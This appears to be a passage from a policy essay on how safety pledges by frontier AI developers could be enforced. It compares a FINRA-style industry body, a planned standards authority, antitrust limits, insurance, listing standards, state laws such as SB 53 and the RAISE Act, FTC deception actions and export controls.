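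- **Membership.** A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. More than 3,000 firms do, and their fees pay for a budget of $1.3 billion.
- **Rules.** FINRA writes them under the SEC's control. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger ones go through public comment and often take a few months.
- **Discipline.** FINRA examines its members and investigates suspected breaches. It can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it for good.
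- **Appeals.** A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

For a broker, M in the deterrence condition is the value of its entire business. A body with the same power over AI developers could threaten a loss far larger than any fine. If a company's American business were worth $50 billion, even a 1% chance of losing it would cost the company an expected $500 million, more than twice the gain from the early release.

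But a threat deters a company only if the company believes it. When FINRA bars one broker out of 3,000, customers can go elsewhere. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, and barring one would disrupt every hospital, bank and government office that relied on its models. The company might therefore reasonably expect not to be barred.

A threat to suspend a single model is more believable, and Thomas includes such a suspension among the possible sanctions. Setting its length also doesn't require an estimate of the company's gain in dollars. If a breach has a 50% chance of detection, a four-month suspension cancels the expected gain from releasing a model two months early, whether the model earns $10 million a month or $1 billion.

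Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, calls enforcement the least developed part of proposals for a FINRA-style industry body. Under Thomas's design, examiners would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, including models that only its staff use. Most disputes would end in a settlement aimed at fixing the problem. The industry body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring, while a government supervisor would reserve its own powers for suspensions and large fines. The supervisor could also step in if the industry body failed to act.

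Thomas also suggests licensing the safety officers who sign off on a company's tests. An officer who could lose a personal licence for approving a bad test would have a good reason to refuse when a manager asks for approval. The licence would work best if the officer could take it to another employer.

FINRA's record is mixed. Bernie Madoff ran an enormous fraud while his firm was a member, and FINRA created a whistleblower office afterwards. In 1994, when FINRA's predecessor oversaw the Nasdaq market, researchers found that dealers there were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC then required more outsiders on the governing board, and Thomas reports that public governors now outnumber industry governors by 12 to 10. The Nasdaq case is a warning for AI because an industry body that brings competitors together for a public purpose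 can also help them act against their customers.

FINRA is also less successful with its worst offenders than its powers suggest, since the power to bar people does little if it is seldom used. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that about 7% of American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015 had a record of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms often hired them.

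### The standards body that three AI companies plan

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on an AI body modelled on FINRA, but the version they now plan lacks the government supervisor included in Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal. Companies would join voluntarily at first but would later have to take part to release a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Also in July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a similar plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

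The federal plan then stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, blames the failure of a draft executive order on public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. The White House accord, which Zuckerberg and Huang signed on 29 September, creates no standards body.

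The three companies decided to go ahead without the government. They tentatively call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李, it would:

1. support outside testing of models before release;
2. set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
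3. specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
4. certify independent auditors.

The third task could matter most for the existing pledges. Under the Seoul text, each company decides for itself what "as appropriate" means, and a shared interpretation would make it much easier to show that a signatory had broken its pledge.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported in September 2026 |
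|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Every American brokerage firm | Undecided |
| Who supervises it | The SEC | No government body |
| What it examines | Members' conduct, records and supervision of staff | Undecided whether it will test models itself |
| Penalties | Fines, repayment, suspension, permanent bar | Not set out |
| Appeals | FINRA, then the SEC, then a federal court | Not set out |

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 September that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. The working group was still considering candidates for chief executive and had not yet approached some of them.

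There is still a good case for the plan. The new body could settle who is qualified to check companies under the White House accord by certifying auditors. It could also write standards much faster than Congress. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis wants the body to have enough money to hire leading experts and pay for large-scale tests.

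The companies founding the body need it least, since they took the top three places in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round of assessment, although the standards might apply to them once their models became capable enough. Without a law, the body could expel a member but could not compel a laggard to join. Expulsion would penalize a member only if membership brought something valuable, such as a certificate that large customers required.

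Smaller companies, by contrast, fear that the body will have too much power over them. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that the real dispute is over who writes the rules and "whose interests the rules are protecting". 李 also reports industry concern that the standards could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have no part in writing them.

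Thomas replies that compliance costs are no great barrier in an industry where the computing power for a single model costs billions of dollars. That is true for the largest developers, but not for small ones. If an assessment cost $20 million, OpenAI would take in that much revenue in about seven hours, while a start-up with annual sales of $50 million would have to spend 40% of them. The charge of self-protection is therefore strongest if the rules apply to every developer, and weak if they apply only to models above a threshold of dangerous capability.

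Setting the threshold is a further problem because members would gain from choosing one that suits them. Thomas would let the government supervisor set it, beginning with models trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations. This measures scale rather than capability, so a developer that learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power would fall below the threshold.

Industry funding creates the same conflict of interest as auditors' fees. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it to the payments that credit-rating agencies took before the 2008 financial crisis from the companies whose debt they rated. It proposes that neutral funders pay for defining what counts as safe, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment.

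### Where competition law gets in the way

A private body that punishes a laggard risks breaking American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering the justifications for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

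Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In the 1930s, American dress designers formed a guild to stop copying and refused to sell to shops that stocked copied designs. The guild held hearings and fined its own members. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against the guild and compared it to an "extra-governmental agency". In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too unsafe to allow.

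The engineers' case is uncomfortable for companies that want to slow down together, because their argument that competition makes them release AI models too soon is much like the one the engineers made. The designers' case would apply if careful AI companies agreed to cut off a careless one, for example by asking cloud providers not to serve it.

Expulsion from an industry body is less risky. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buyers' cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. It suggested that the answer might differ if the cooperative had market power or controlled something rivals needed to compete. Expulsion deters a lagging AI company only if membership is valuable, but the more the company needs membership to compete, the more legally suspect its expulsion becomes.

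Companies have already been sued over talk of a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in an essay for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

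The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". A court would have to decide whether four executives who publicly agree with an essay have made an agreement, and it is far from obvious that they have. But successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, so a company's lawyers may advise silence even when the claim is weak.

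Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that the companies did not need to wait for one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to write an exemption into law, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies.

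Officials have been suspicious too. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse".

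There are alternatives to a broad exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. An article in Lawfare proposes that Congress create safe harbours for such work. It adds that, without new legislation, the Justice Department and the FTC could announce in guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have an opportunity to do so because they are revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*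 (2026).

Such guidance would help companies share test methods and warnings, which makes a lapse easier to detect. It would do less for joint punishment, because a promise to apply the rule of reason to research would not protect an agreement to boycott a rival or delay every company's next model. FINRA can discipline competing firms because Congress wrote its role into law and the SEC supervises it, and an AI body would probably need similar support. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. As a temporary substitute, Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability.

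### What can insurers, customers and stock exchanges do?

A company that depends on a laggard's business, or sells it something essential, can impose terms on it without joining any agreement. An insurer can raise the laggard's premium, and a customer can refuse to buy its products.

Insurers have the best incentive to look closely, because they pay for accidents. But they can lose only as much as they cover. Thomas notes that private insurers together offer policies of only $500 million on a nuclear plant, less than the $750 million to $2 billion that covers a single commercial aircraft. An AI catastrophe could cost far more, and a developer would go bankrupt long before paying for the damage. If a company worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion of harm, it could pay for at most 5% of it, so neither the company nor its insurer would have a financial reason to prevent the other 95%.

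Cybersecurity insurance is a more encouraging example. After decades of failure, insurers have recently made their customers safer by requiring basic precautions, such as prompt software updates and a second proof of identity at login. Thomas considers this a limited success because insurance reduced the worst practices without enforcing the best ones. But for a weakest-link hazard such as the theft of model weights, safety depends on the worst practices.

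Governments are among the largest buyers of software, and Thomas proposes that federal agencies buy only from developers that follow approved safety standards. A laggard would lose its federal contracts, but this would be a small penalty for a company that sells mainly to consumers or gives its model weights away. Large private customers could set similar conditions, though an agreement among them to shut out one developer could raise antitrust problems.

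Investors may gain some influence as AI companies sell shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering doing so in July 2026, according to Claims Journal. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards (Traders Magazine, *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, 2026).

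A listing standard can have force because losing a listing makes it harder for a company to raise money. But companies choose where to list. A careful developer could choose a strict exchange to show investors that it has nothing to hide, while a laggard could list on an exchange without the standard. The standard would apply to the laggard only if the larger exchanges adopted it or the SEC required it on all exchanges.

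Thomas describes another scheme that would give companies a reason to watch one another. A government would certify private safety bodies, and their members would receive protection from some lawsuits. If one member's lapse led the government to withdraw a body's certificate, every member would lose that protection. Suppose a body has six members, and each values the protection at $100 million a year. A lapse that lost the certificate would cost the other five a combined $500 million a year, so members would have good reason to inspect one another closely. They would also have a reason to help hide a lapse, so the scheme would still need outside inspectors.

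### Fines and orders from the state

State laws are the first to set fines for failing to follow some of the practices in the pledges. California's Senate Bill 53 is already in force, and New York has opened registration for the companies that its RAISE Act will cover, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
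| Framework | Publish one and follow it | Publish one |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, also covers large frontier developers and takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028. Audits make violations more likely to be detected, so they can strengthen deterrence even if the fines stay the same.

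The fines alone are too small. California would have to prove 200 separate violations, and impose the maximum fine for each, to cancel the gain from the early release in the example. The revenue limit also exempts a small company with a very capable model, even though such a company could determine how safe everyone is.

A law with small fines can still matter. Many managers obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, and a public finding against a company could frighten customers and investors. The laws also produce incident reports and published frameworks that other people can use against a laggard.

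OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes that Congress write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law and then prevent states from adding their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That would extend the same duties to laggards nationwide. But if Congress copied the fines too, no state could raise them.

A broken pledge can also count as deception. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, and a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be doing so. SB 53 specifically bans materially false or misleading statements by a large developer about whether it follows its safety framework.

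In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and accepted a binding order. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order, 5,000 times the RAISE Act's maximum for a first violation. But the penalty came seven years after the settlement, and it punished the breach of the order rather than of the original promise. Vague promises are also harder to enforce than precise ones, because it would be hard to prove that a company had lied about a "strong commitment" to safety. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives careful lawyers another reason to keep a pledge vague.

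The harshest penalty so far came under export control law, which has little to do with safety pledges. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and restored them on 1 July. The government also pressed OpenAI to make significant changes before it released its Sol model. Claims Journal reports that both companies called the measures excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

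Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was more than $11.5 billion. If the two models brought in a tenth of that, 19 days without them would have cost about $240 million, minus whatever customers spent on its other models instead. A penalty of that size could deter the early release in the example, and the government imposed it without a trial.

Export controls show that the American government can stop a model quickly, but they did not fall on a laggard. Anthropic, the company affected, had the highest score in the AI Safety Index a few weeks later. Officials were responding to what the models could do, and no published rule specified what precautions would have spared a developer. A penalty based on a model's capability rather than its developer's carelessness gives companies little reason to be more careful and some reason to reveal less about their models. To improve a laggard's conduct,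 the government would have to announce in advance what triggers the controls and let companies appeal.

### When does legal pressure make self-regulation real?

The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried to combine self-policing with the threat of enforcement by reducing penalties for companies that look for, report and correct their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that promised to police themselves went on to comply better.

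Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with a poor compliance record were also significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's own wish to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

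The finding about inspections fits the minimum-effort game, in which players are careful if they expect the others to be. A plant manager who knows that inspectors also visit competitors has less reason to fear that honesty will put the plant at a disadvantage. The United States has no comparable inspectors for AI companies. Illinois's audits could provide some of this oversight, but not before 2028.

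The finding about threats is harder to apply. Regulators could punish every plant in the study for breaking the law, so the finding does not show that penalties are useless. A plant that promised to police itself only to escape a specific threat probably had little interest in the promise once the threat had passed. Some companies may have signed the White House accord mainly to avoid something stricter, and they would need the closest watching after the deadlines pass. The study compares plants that differed in many ways, so the threat may not fully explain the result.

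The result for plants with poor records is the most troubling for joint pledges, because a weakest-link hazard depends on companies like these. In Gujarat, by contrast, the dirtiest factories cut pollution the most once honest auditors reported to a regulator that could punish them. Those factories had not promised to improve, but the regulator now knew how much they polluted, and they had reason to fear its response.
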